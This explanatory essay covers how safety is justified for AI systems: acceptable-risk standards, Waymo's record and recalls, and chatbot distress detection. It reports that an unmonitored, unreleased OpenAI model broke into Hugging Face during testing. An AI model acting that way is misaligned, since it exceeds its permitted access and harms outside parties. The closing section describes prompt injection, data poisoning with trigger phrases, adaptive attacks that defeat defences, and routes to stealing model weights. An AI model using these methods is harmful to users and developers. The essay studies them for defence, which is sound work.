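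Requiring an AI system to be only as safe as the method it replaces is too low a standard if that method was dangerous. An autonomous sprayer could be safer than a worker with a leaking tank on his back and still lack a £50 bumper switch. The comparison can also hide a change in who is harmed. If the sprayer prevents ten tractor drivers from dying in rollovers but kills eight walkers, fewer people die, but the walkers never agreed to the exchange. Some AI abilities also have no obvious predecessor to compare them with.

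Following the state of the art avoids the need for accident records, but it can turn into copying whatever everyone else does. If no developer filtered dangerous material out of its training data, each could defend the omission by pointing to the others. HSE warns that a universal practice in an industry is not necessarily good practice. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) found the European Commission's draft definition of "state of the art" vague to the point of being circular, because it was unclear whether technical standards had to match the state of the art or defined it.

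### The European rules

The EU AI Act applies a feasibility test to design measures and also requires a judgement that the residual risk is acceptable. In the version of Article 9 that the European Commission publishes with amendments up to July 2026, this judgement covers the residual risk from each hazard and from the system as a whole. Providers must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they define beforehand. The article sets no numerical limit, does not mention cost, and does not specify who judges whether the risk is acceptable.

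Read literally, this can be much stricter than ALARP. If the sprayer counts as high-risk and a £20,000 sensor is technically feasible, the maker has to fit it, even though it costs more than five times the ALARP limit.

The Commission's first draft, from 2021, went further and required providers to reduce risk "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino called this unworkable, because a provider can always add one more measure. They had evidence from medical devices, where European officials had insisted on a similar rule with no room for economic considerations. The organisations that certify devices said they were unsure where to stop, and some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document.

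The European Parliament proposed the words "technically feasible", which the final law includes. It also wanted providers to weigh measures against a system's benefits, and residual risk to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". Article 9 doesn't explicitly call for weighing benefits, and it omits "reasonably" from that phrase. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* argues for interpreting the Act through proportionality and ALARP (reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable"). That seems sensible, since otherwise a provider would have to keep adding measures as long as any more were technically feasible. But a provider that left out a feasible sensor because of its price would be taking a legal risk.

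The European code of practice lets developers of the most capable general-purpose models set their own limits on acceptable risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers write and justify their own acceptance criteria, including measurable tiers of risk, at least one of which their models have not yet reached. The tiers can depend on a model's abilities, its behavioural tendencies or an estimate of the risk itself. Developers must leave a safety margin for abilities that emerge after testing, tests that fail to draw out what the model can do, and safeguards that people get around. They go ahead only if they determine that the risk is acceptable.

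Henry Papadatos, who commented on drafts of the code, welcomes this in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025) because companies have to choose their limits before a release is at stake. He would still like regulators to set explicit limits eventually, as they do in aviation. The US aviation regulator accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years for a single plane flying continuously. Papadatos concedes that equivalent limits are hard to define for AI while AI risk management is so immature.

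### Probabilities that nobody can measure

Most of these tests need a probability, and for rare disasters there may be no good way to get one. Even the sprayer's figure of 1 in 10,000 is hard to establish. To be 95% confident from field experience alone that the risk is no higher, the maker would need about 30,000 machine-years without a death. That is 1,000 sprayers working for thirty years, during which the software would change many times. There is no comparable record for a model that might help someone cause a pandemic, and waiting for one would mean risking the disaster the safeguards are meant to prevent.

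An HSE example shows how much the justified spending on safety depends on the estimated probability of an accident. An explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure 340, but has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year. Eliminating the risk over the plant's 25-year life is worth £9,283, using HSE's 2003 value of £1,336,800 per death prevented. Even at ten times the £9,283, the company might reasonably have to spend only about £93,000. If the explosion is a hundred times more likely than the analysts thought, that figure rises to £9.3 million.

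HSE replies that a calculation can't be the whole argument. Companies have to follow good practice whatever the result, and they should vary their assumptions to check whether the conclusion still holds. HSE also doesn't accept uncertainty as a reason to delay prevention.

These calculations are more useful for comparing safeguards than for proving that a machine is safe. If one sensor prevents half of a certain type of accident and another prevents a quarter, the first is twice as effective, however often these accidents happen. Not knowing how often they happen matters much more when the maker wants to show that no sensor is needed.

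Capability thresholds rely on an implicit guess about how likely and how severe the harm would be. A developer can test whether a model is able to do something dangerous without knowing how often anyone will try, but somebody had to make that guess to decide which ability was the dangerous one. Some models of misuse make the guess explicit by comparing expected harm with a threshold.

### Lives in pounds

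Many people find it repugnant to value a life at £2.5 million. The usual defence is that the figure is a rate for small reductions in risk, not the price of any particular person. The sprayer's sensor reduces the yearly chance of a death by 1 in 20,000, which at that rate is worth £125 per machine per year. A maker who refuses to name a figure still has to decide whether to fit the sensor. Turning down a £3,000 sensor for 1,000 machines means declining to spend £3 million to prevent half a death, or £6 million per death.

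The complaint that the sums ignore who bears the risk is harder to answer. The sensor is worth £1.25 million whether it protects the farmer, who profits from the sprayer, or seasonal workers who had no say in buying it. HSE's fixed limits deal with the worst cases, because no cost-benefit sum can justify an intolerable risk to an individual. HSE also sets a stricter limit for the public because other people impose the risk on them. It tells companies to consider the person most exposed to a hazard, so they can't hide a large risk to one worker in a small average.

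Below the limits, though, the calculation doesn't account for fairness. HSE does consider what it calls societal concerns, such as harm to children or an accident that kills many people together. But it acknowledges there are no agreed weights for comparing, say, a child's death with an elderly person's. Combining ALARP with a fixed limit is better than using either alone, but someone still has to make a moral judgement about how the remaining risk is shared.

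### Limits that their authors can move

A company that sets its own capability threshold can also change it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out when the company considers a model too dangerous to release. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any adjustment and to check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

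Anthropic had committed to pausing development or release of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026, it removed its unilateral commitments to pause.

OpenAI then announced a rewrite of its framework in August 2026, after concluding that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the critical threshold for hacking ability. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), another reason was that one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. The threshold did have some effect, since OpenAI paused work on Astra. OpenAI also made new monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% extra computing. But because OpenAI is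 rewriting its rules just as a model may have reached one of their thresholds, it can't expect outsiders to take the new rules on trust.

There are decent arguments for flexibility. Most of OpenAI's framework dated from December 2023, and the company said the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. A developer that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead. If a rival has already released a model with a dangerous ability, withholding a similar model may prevent little harm.

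If every developer reserves the right to relax its safeguards when a rival does, the least careful developer can end up setting the standard for everyone. HSE doesn't accept a British manufacturer's finances or its industry's habits as an excuse for omitting a reasonably practicable measure, and it can insist on this because it holds all the competing firms to the same rule. No AI developer can do that to its rivals, so the problem would remain even if all developers were sincere. The European code makes changes easier to spot by requiring developers to document their reasons and send the updated framework to the EU's AI Office within five business days, but developers still choose the limits.

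Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that any decision about acceptable risk involves values, so regulators and the people affected should have a say in it. British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar view in *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026. The report lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety, starting with "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds". The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. Britain has had a published limit on a worker's yearly risk of death for decades, but it has no equivalent for the most capable AI models.

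## How are safeguards against injury to people justified?

Once somebody has decided how much risk is acceptable, the maker has to show that the machine's safeguards keep the risk within that limit. Makers of driverless vehicles have engineering standards for this, and one maker now has a driving record of more than 270 million miles. A chatbot can also contribute to an injury or death through what it tells a person in crisis, but there is much less evidence about safeguards against this.

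### Operating limits, sensors, monitors and safe states

The cheapest safeguard is often to restrict where and when a machine runs. Engineers call the permitted conditions its operational design domain. For the sprayer, these could be mapped fields, in daylight, with the wind below some limit. A narrow domain also reduces what the maker has to prove. For example, the maker doesn't have to show that a machine is safe at night if it only runs during the day.

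Regulators approve these limits for driverless cars. In November 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved a wider domain for Waymo, with San Diego and Sacramento among the additions, according to the company's *Advice Letter 0004*. Tightening the limits can also serve as a temporary measure after a failure. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes how an empty Waymo car came upon an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in April 2026. Waymo had no permanent fix ready, so it restricted driving in bad weather and updated its maps, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall (2026).

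Operating limits work only if the machine can detect when it has reached one. For example, a machine that must not spray in fog needs a way to detect fog.

Redundant sensors are a second kind of protection, since dust that blinds a camera may not blind a radar. The designer has to decide what happens when the sensors disagree. Suppose three sensors each miss 1% of people and each raise a false alarm 1% of the time, independently. If the sprayer stops whenever any sensor detects somebody, it misses one person in a million, but the false alarm rate rises to about 3%. If it stops only when at least two do, the miss and false alarm rates are both about 0.03%. As with any layered safeguards, the real miss rate is higher when a common cause, such as thick dust, impairs several sensors at once.

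A monitor is a separate device that checks the learned component and can override it. Lui Sha, a computer scientist, set out the idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complicated controller does the work, and a simple one, which engineers can verify thoroughly, takes over when the system approaches a dangerous condition. The sprayer's monitor could be a laser scanner with its own small computer that cuts the drive whenever an object is within stopping distance. At speed *v*, with reaction time *t* and braking deceleration *a*, that distance is

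*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*.

The sprayer needs 3.15 metres to stop from 3 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 2 metres per second squared, and 10.8 metres from twice that speed. An engineer can check every line of a program this short and test the scanner and brakes in the ordinary way.

The proof covers only what the monitor measures, though. A laser scanner can't distinguish a kneeling worker from tall wheat. If the maker mounts it above the crop to avoid constant false stops, the monitor will reliably trigger a stop for anything above that height but miss the worker.

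When the monitor takes over, it needs a safe state to bring the machine to. A car on a freeway has no safe state as good as the sprayer's, because stopping in a lane of moving traffic can cause a crash.

### Failure rates and neural networks

Functional safety is the engineering discipline that deals with harm from malfunctioning electronics. Under ISO 26262, its main standard for road vehicles, developers grade each hazard and must meet stricter targets for the worse ones. The target for the strictest grade is less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. Software doesn't wear out, so the standard sets no such failure rate for it. Developers instead write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code, and review and test the result.

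A hardware failure rate doesn't cover all of a neural network's errors, because the network can miss a pedestrian while every chip works perfectly. A reviewer also can't find and check the part that implements "detect a kneeling person", because nobody wrote the network's behaviour line by line.

The network's error rate on individual pictures isn't enough to justify relying on it, because it doesn't measure how long the network might keep missing the same person. Suppose the sprayer's camera takes ten pictures a second and the network misses people in 1% of pictures. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing somebody for a whole second would be 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. But successive pictures are nearly identical, so a network that misses a worker in deep shade will probably miss the same worker in the next picture too.

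ISO 21448 (2022) covers harm from a vehicle that works as built but wasn't designed well enough for the situation. Developers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun on a wet road, and sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They redesign the system to address known hazards and search for unknown ones through simulation and road testing.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this approach to AI in road vehicles. It treats the training data as part of the design, so developers set requirements for the data as well as for the network. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), which applies beyond vehicles, sorts AI technology by whether existing safety standards can cover it, could cover it with extra measures, or can't cover it by any known method. It also distinguishes systems where AI makes the safety decision from systems where separate equipment prevents the AI from affecting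 safety. This distinction strongly supports using the scanner on the sprayer.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case and lists the topics the case must address. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which measure whether the case's claims still hold in use. If a case includes the claim that a car recognises closed lanes, each time the car enters one counts against that claim, even if nobody gets hurt.

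These documents require a better argument, but the developer still has to find evidence for it. None of them sets a failure rate that a neural network must meet.

### How much driving counts as proof

The most direct evidence is a long record without deaths. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out how long in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They took the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the benchmark. If a car has a chance *p* of a fatal event in each mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without one is

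(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*).

To be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as the benchmark, the developer needs a record so long that a car exactly at the benchmark would have only a 5% chance of matching it. Setting e^(−*pn*) to 0.05 gives

*n* = 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

The same rule gives the 30,000 machine-years that the sprayer's maker would need. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover the distance, and concluded that developers could not prove safety before release by test driving alone.

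The result holds only if there are no deaths. After one death, the developer needs about 435 million miles for the same confidence, and after two, about 578 million. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take around 8.8 billion miles. These estimates assume that the software and the roads stay the same throughout.

"Driving to Safety" (2016) estimated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. At the time, that distance was a reason to look for other evidence of safety. Waymo's cars have now driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

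### What Waymo's record shows

In its own analysis of those miles, which run to June 2026, Waymo found 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a benchmark of 3.77, or about 180 crashes instead of more than 1,000. It found 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, about 3 instead of 58.

The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the same areas. Waymo takes their crashes from police records, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. Because Americans don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, Waymo raises the figure for human drivers to account for them. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

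Waymo also counts the vehicles involved in crashes instead of the crashes themselves. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The second rate is the fair comparison for a fleet whose crashes mostly involve cars from outside the fleet.

A company's analysis of its own product deserves some suspicion, but these methods have been peer reviewed and anyone can download the data. An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, also supports the company's findings. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covered about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes.

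*Rise of the machines*, the underlying paper, explains that the institute's researchers read accounts of crashes of every severity and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By that standard, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes. The institute's miles are largely a subset of Waymo's, so the study is better seen as a check on the method than as a second body of evidence.

The driving record is too short to show whether Waymo's cars reduce deaths. At the 2016 benchmark rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about three deaths. A fleet with two deaths over that distance could be as dangerous as the average driver or several times safer. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to report a separate result for deaths, and counts them with serious injuries. It also cites a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when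 it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but the simulation tests the software only on crashes that human drivers have already had.

The average driver is also a lower standard than the one in British law, a careful and competent driver. Waymo has compared its software with an attentive, sober driver in research on avoiding collisions, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

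The overall figure combines results that vary widely by crash type and city. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. The improvement was much smaller for front-to-rear injury crashes, with 88 compared with 169 for human drivers. These now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and Waymo counts them regardless of fault. The institute found 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, the rate was 4% higher, though Collision Repair Mag notes that this figure is based on only about 555,000 miles, too few to support a firm conclusion.

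Waymo also pools many versions of its software, so a new version could be worse for a while without noticeably changing the total. Its benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, and its cities get hardly any snow. The biggest gap is that both analyses exclude freeways.

Waymo's competitors don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't make the same comparison for them. David Harkey, the institute's president, said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

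### The freeway ban and the recalls

Waymo's safeguards had problems on freeways in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted in July, describes the first incidents. In April, six cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

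One cause was the software "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". ISO 21448 is meant for this kind of problem, because the cars could operate exactly as programmed and still end up among construction workers.

Waymo updated its software to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car when it might be in one. The company began to return to freeways on June 25. Its recall report described the software changes but gave no figure for how often an updated car would still enter a closed lane.

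*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eleven more such incidents between October 1 and November 9, three of them on November 9. In a separate incident that week, a car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways from November 11, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the department cited the failure of the earlier corrective actions. The department will lift the ban when Waymo demonstrates that it has taken effective ones.

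Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other cities too. It recalled all 4,488 of its cars. An earlier software fix didn't work, so its remedy for now is an operating limit that keeps the cars off freeways while it works on another fix.

The 82% figure applies only to surface streets, so the ban doesn't contradict it. Waymo says that none of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they wouldn't have appeared in its injury statistics even if those had covered freeways. A safety performance indicator of the kind UL 4600 recommends would have included every one. An outsider would also need to know how many freeway miles Waymo drove before and after the June update to tell whether the update had made the incidents rarer.

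In December 2025, Waymo recalled cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Waymo said it had finished installing the remedy that November. Most of the incidents now under review happened after that, according to *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026), and NHTSA is investigating whether the remedy was adequate.

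In the other case, a police officer was directing traffic at an intersection. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a car followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of them. Waymo completed an update for this on November 6.

In the school bus cases, the cars gave the right command but ended it too soon. The officer's case seems similar. Both resemble the sprayer that sets off again when a worker kneels behind the crop. An analyst using STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) can find that hazard in advance. A low injury rate is good evidence about the total harm on familiar streets but weak evidence that any particular safeguard works.

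### Chatbot users in distress

A chatbot can harm people by encouraging a suicidal person, reinforcing a delusion or keeping a lonely teenager from seeking help. Its safeguards roughly correspond to those in vehicles. Age limits restrict who can use it and how, a distress detector monitors the conversation, and handing the user over to human help is the closest equivalent to a vehicle's safe state.

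A distress detector is usually a classifier, a smaller AI model that scores messages or whole conversations for signs of risk. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. When so few users are at risk, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 90% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would find 1,350 of the 1,500 at risk and flag almost 10,000 others, so about seven in eight flags would be wrong.

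A false alarm is tolerable if the system only shows a crisis line's number, but it is a serious problem if someone calls a parent or the police. Companies therefore generally require stronger evidence for stronger measures. Under the parental controls OpenAI introduced in September 2025, trained staff review signs of acute distress in a teenager's account before the company alerts a parent.

Detection prevents injury only if it leads to a useful response. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege in a lawsuit that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without stopping the conversations. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If both counts are accurate, OpenAI's systems repeatedly flagged his messages and directed him to help without preventing his death.

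Protecting minors also requires knowing who they are. A company can ask for a date of birth, which a child can make up, or estimate age from a face or from the way somebody uses the chatbot. The US standards agency NIST tested face-based systems in 2024, and the best one was off by an average of about three years on one large set of photographs. With errors of that size, a system can easily mistake a 16-year-old for an adult. A company can compensate by treating everyone who seems younger than, say, 25 as a minor until they show identification, but then many adults have to do so to use the full service. OpenAI chose to give users the under-18 version when its system is unsure.

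The developers' own tests show clear progress, particularly on short exchanges. In October 2025, OpenAI tested an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm. The model behaved as the company wanted in 91% of them, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases, so the 9% failure rate on this test is not the failure rate in ordinary use.

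Anthropic published more varied results that December in *Protecting the well-being of our users*. Its model Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk, and in 86% of longer simulated conversations. When the model took over real conversations that older versions had begun, some of which had already gone badly, the figure fell to 70%. An earlier model, Opus 4.1, scored 97.2%, 56% and 36% on the same three tests. The two models performed almost equally well on single messages but very differently in long conversations, so a justification based on single messages would miss most of the important failures. Newer models have since replaced both.

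### Why the outcome is so hard to measure

All of these scores measure whether a reply looks right to a clinician or an automated grader. The psychiatrists and psychologists who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. When experts disagree that often, nobody can use their ratings to show that a model is 95% reliable.

In an independent test published in *Psychiatric Services*, Ryan McBain and colleagues (2025) had 13 clinicians rate 30 questions about suicide by risk, then put each question to three chatbots 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude gave direct answers to the lowest-risk questions and never to the highest-risk ones. The chatbots were inconsistent on the questions in between, where it is also hardest to say what the right answer would be.

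Safeguards are meant to reduce injuries and deaths, but the company rarely learns about either. A user who stops writing may have recovered, lost interest or died. Users who got worse might have done so anyway.

Researchers could in principle test this with a trial, but it would have to be enormous. Suppose that one in 1,000 flagged users would die by suicide within a year, and that a better safeguard prevents a quarter of those deaths. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical confidence, researchers would need about 220,000 flagged users in each of two groups, and would have to find out a year later who had died. The largest companies have enough users but lack the death records, and linking those records to private conversations would raise serious privacy objections. It would also be wrong to leave one group unprotected, so the trial would have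 to compare two safeguards that both seem reasonable. That would make the difference smaller and require an even larger trial.

Companies can easily count some things, such as how many people tap a crisis line's number. But that count may include people who never speak to anyone and miss people who call a friend instead.

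## How are safeguards against attacks on the system justified?

Waymo's driving record is strong evidence about how its cars handle ordinary traffic, but it is little evidence about how they handle attacks, because hardly anyone was seriously trying to take control of them. To justify a safeguard against attack, the designer has to show either that capable people tried to break it and failed, or why no attempt could succeed.

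### Theft, poisoning, false signals and hidden instructions

Some attackers want the model itself. Anyone who copies a general-purpose model's weights can train away its refusals and avoid every safeguard that runs on the developer's servers.

Other attackers poison the training data, which means tampering with it so that the finished model misbehaves, often only when a particular phrase appears. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. This worked on models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. An attacker who controls only a tiny share of the data can therefore still succeed. If someone plants 25,000 documents, a screen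 that removes 99% of them leaves 250, as many as the attack in the study needed.

An attacker can also fool a machine by altering the objects its sensors detect. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. Without altering the classifier, they made it mistake the sign for a speed limit sign in about 85% of video frames from a moving car. Stickers that fool the sprayer's camera probably wouldn't fool its laser scanner, which is another reason to have both.

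In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. One example is the weather bulletin with "Spray the footpath at noon" hidden in it. The attack works because a language model receives the user's request and the bulletin as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between instructions and information. Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak, in which the user tries to get round the safeguards.

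### Why a high pass rate proves little

Researchers often test defences against prompt injection on a fixed set of attacks. *AgentDojo* (2024), a common benchmark, has 97 ordinary tasks, such as counting the day's appointments, and 27 goals for an attacker, such as getting the agent to email a security code to a stranger. A defence that blocks 99% of a benchmark's attacks may still fail against real attackers, who can use attacks that aren't in the benchmark.

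Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attacks to each defence. In the automated attacks, a program proposed an input, scored how well it worked, and used the score to improve the next one. The team's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

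Two of the safeguards against prompt injection, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Adaptive attacks also raised the success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, from 2% to 96%. MELON runs the agent a second time on a harmless task and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action in both runs. Attacks succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without using knowledge of how it worked, and 95% of the time with that knowledge.

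Even without adapting, an attacker gains a lot from persistence. If a filter misses 1% of attacks and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts gets through is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

A company can block an account after a few suspicious attempts. Blocking accounts helps less against prompt injection, because the attacker can often buy the same product and practice the attack in private.

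Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of computing power in these tests and, when testing filters, the filter's own confidence score. They did not try to measure how few resources an attack needed. A developer might therefore object that the tests were unfair. But in a competition they also ran, more than 500 people with only limited information about the defences found successful attacks in every scenario. On a subset where the team compared people with the automated search, people collectively beat all the defences and the search beat 69%.

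Testing cannot prove that a defence is unbreakable. At most, a developer can report that a determined red team failed to break it, along with who was on the team, how long they had and what they knew.

### Detection and design

Many defences rely on a filter to detect attacks, and the developer argues that it catches enough of them to make the remaining risk small. Nasr and colleagues tested four such filters. They got past three more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Many of the successful inputs looked like routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also block a lot of legitimate text. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

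Filters can also make an agent much less useful. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack with no defence, and 32% with a detection filter. Repeating the user's request raised the figure to 70%, so a developer who chose by this measure and by results against the fixed attacks would have picked a defence that adaptive attacks defeat almost every time. The scores are also flawed because the injected text in some tasks replaces information the agent needs, such as the details of a bill it has to pay, so the agent could not complete those tasks with any defence.

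A design-based argument is meant to show that untrusted text can't trigger a dangerous action, even if it fools the model completely. The simplest version relies on least privilege, which means giving each component only the permissions its job requires. For example, the sprayer's language model could be allowed to request a route and a dose, while a separate valve controller keeps the nozzles closed outside the mapped field. An engineer can check the controller's code and show that no sentence in a weather bulletin could make it spray the footpath, provided the language model has no way to edit the map.

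Least privilege is harder to apply to an office agent, which may need to read strangers' emails and also send files. CaMeL, a leading design-based defence, instead separates data from commands. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). One language model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps. A second model reads the untrusted material but has no tools, so it can only return values such as a date or an address. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks fixed rules before each action. One rule might forbid sending a confidential file to an address that came from a stranger's email.

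CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, while an undefended agent completed 84%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens.

Some of that loss comes from having to plan before reading anything. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the method to teams of agents, explains that the planning model has to write the code for processing a tool's output before it sees that output. The agents needed a full description of the output's format to do reasonably well. Writing those descriptions is a modest, one-time job. A request such as "do whatever Anna asks in her email" is a more basic problem, because the user intends the commands to come from the untrusted text.

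CaMeL's provable guarantee covers which actions untrusted text can influence, but not whether the text is true. Suppose the farmer asks the sprayer to "do the lower field before it rains", and an attacker falsifies the forecast so that rain seems an hour away. The machine would still spray the right field, but it would hurry, producing finer droplets that could drift into the stream. The guarantee also holds only if the rules are right and the software enforces them correctly. Any argument that relies on isolation has the same weakness, and AI companies have run tests in environments they wrongly believed were offline.

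Even so, a safeguard against attack is better justified by its design, because a reviewer can check the design without guessing what attackers will try next. A maker should rely on design for the few actions that could do serious harm, and can use filters to reduce attacks on everything else, where an occasional miss is tolerable.

### The hijacked tool in the Binance theft

In October 2026, North Korean hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with the help of one of the company's own AI tools. *Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) summarises the company's investigation. In June, an employee trying to install an AI coding tool clicked a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered program. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the hackers had learned who worked on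 its wallet software. In September, they offered another engineer a fake job interview with a programming assignment that contained malicious code.

On October 20, the attackers used an internal Binance AI tool to help them reach two more engineers' computers. Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that this was the only new element. The rest of the attack, which Segal said did not require a model, relied on familiar methods and weaknesses, including reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software.

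The AI tool was therefore one weak point among several, and the theft is not good evidence that AI makes companies easier to rob. But it does show a limit of many defences against prompt injection, which assume that the user is honest. The attackers were working from an employee's compromised machine. If the tool mistook their requests for the employee's, a filter on incoming documents would have found nothing, and CaMeL would have treated the requests as trusted. Least privilege would still have limited the damage, because intruders can't use a tool to reach other engineers' computers if the tool has no access to them.

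Segal also recommends a design measure, advising engineers to run unfamiliar code on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer they can delete afterwards. This protects them whether or not they notice anything wrong. The advice is more persuasive because Segal's company sells a detection product.

### Five security levels for model weights

Most developers of the most capable models keep their weights secret, and they usually justify how they protect them by first identifying the attackers they expect. Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND set out five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), each corresponding to a type of attacker. A developer meets a level if its security is likely to stop that type of attacker.

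| Level | Attacker | Rough means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operation by a leading state agency or similar body | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operation by the most capable such bodies | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

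RAND identified 38 ways to attack the weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff. To argue that it meets level 3, a developer should name the measure that blocks each route and report what happened when a red team with comparable means tried that route. A long list of measures isn't enough, because an attacker needs only one open route. In 2024, RAND judged that no developer could yet reach level 5 and that doing so would probably take years of research and help from governments.

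Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is a public example of part of such an argument. It describes more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take up 2 terabytes. A thief could copy it in about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but would need 23 days at 1 megabyte per second, which gives the company far more time to notice. The limit works even against a completely new method of breaking in, but it doesn't stop someone from physically taking a hard drive that holds the weights.

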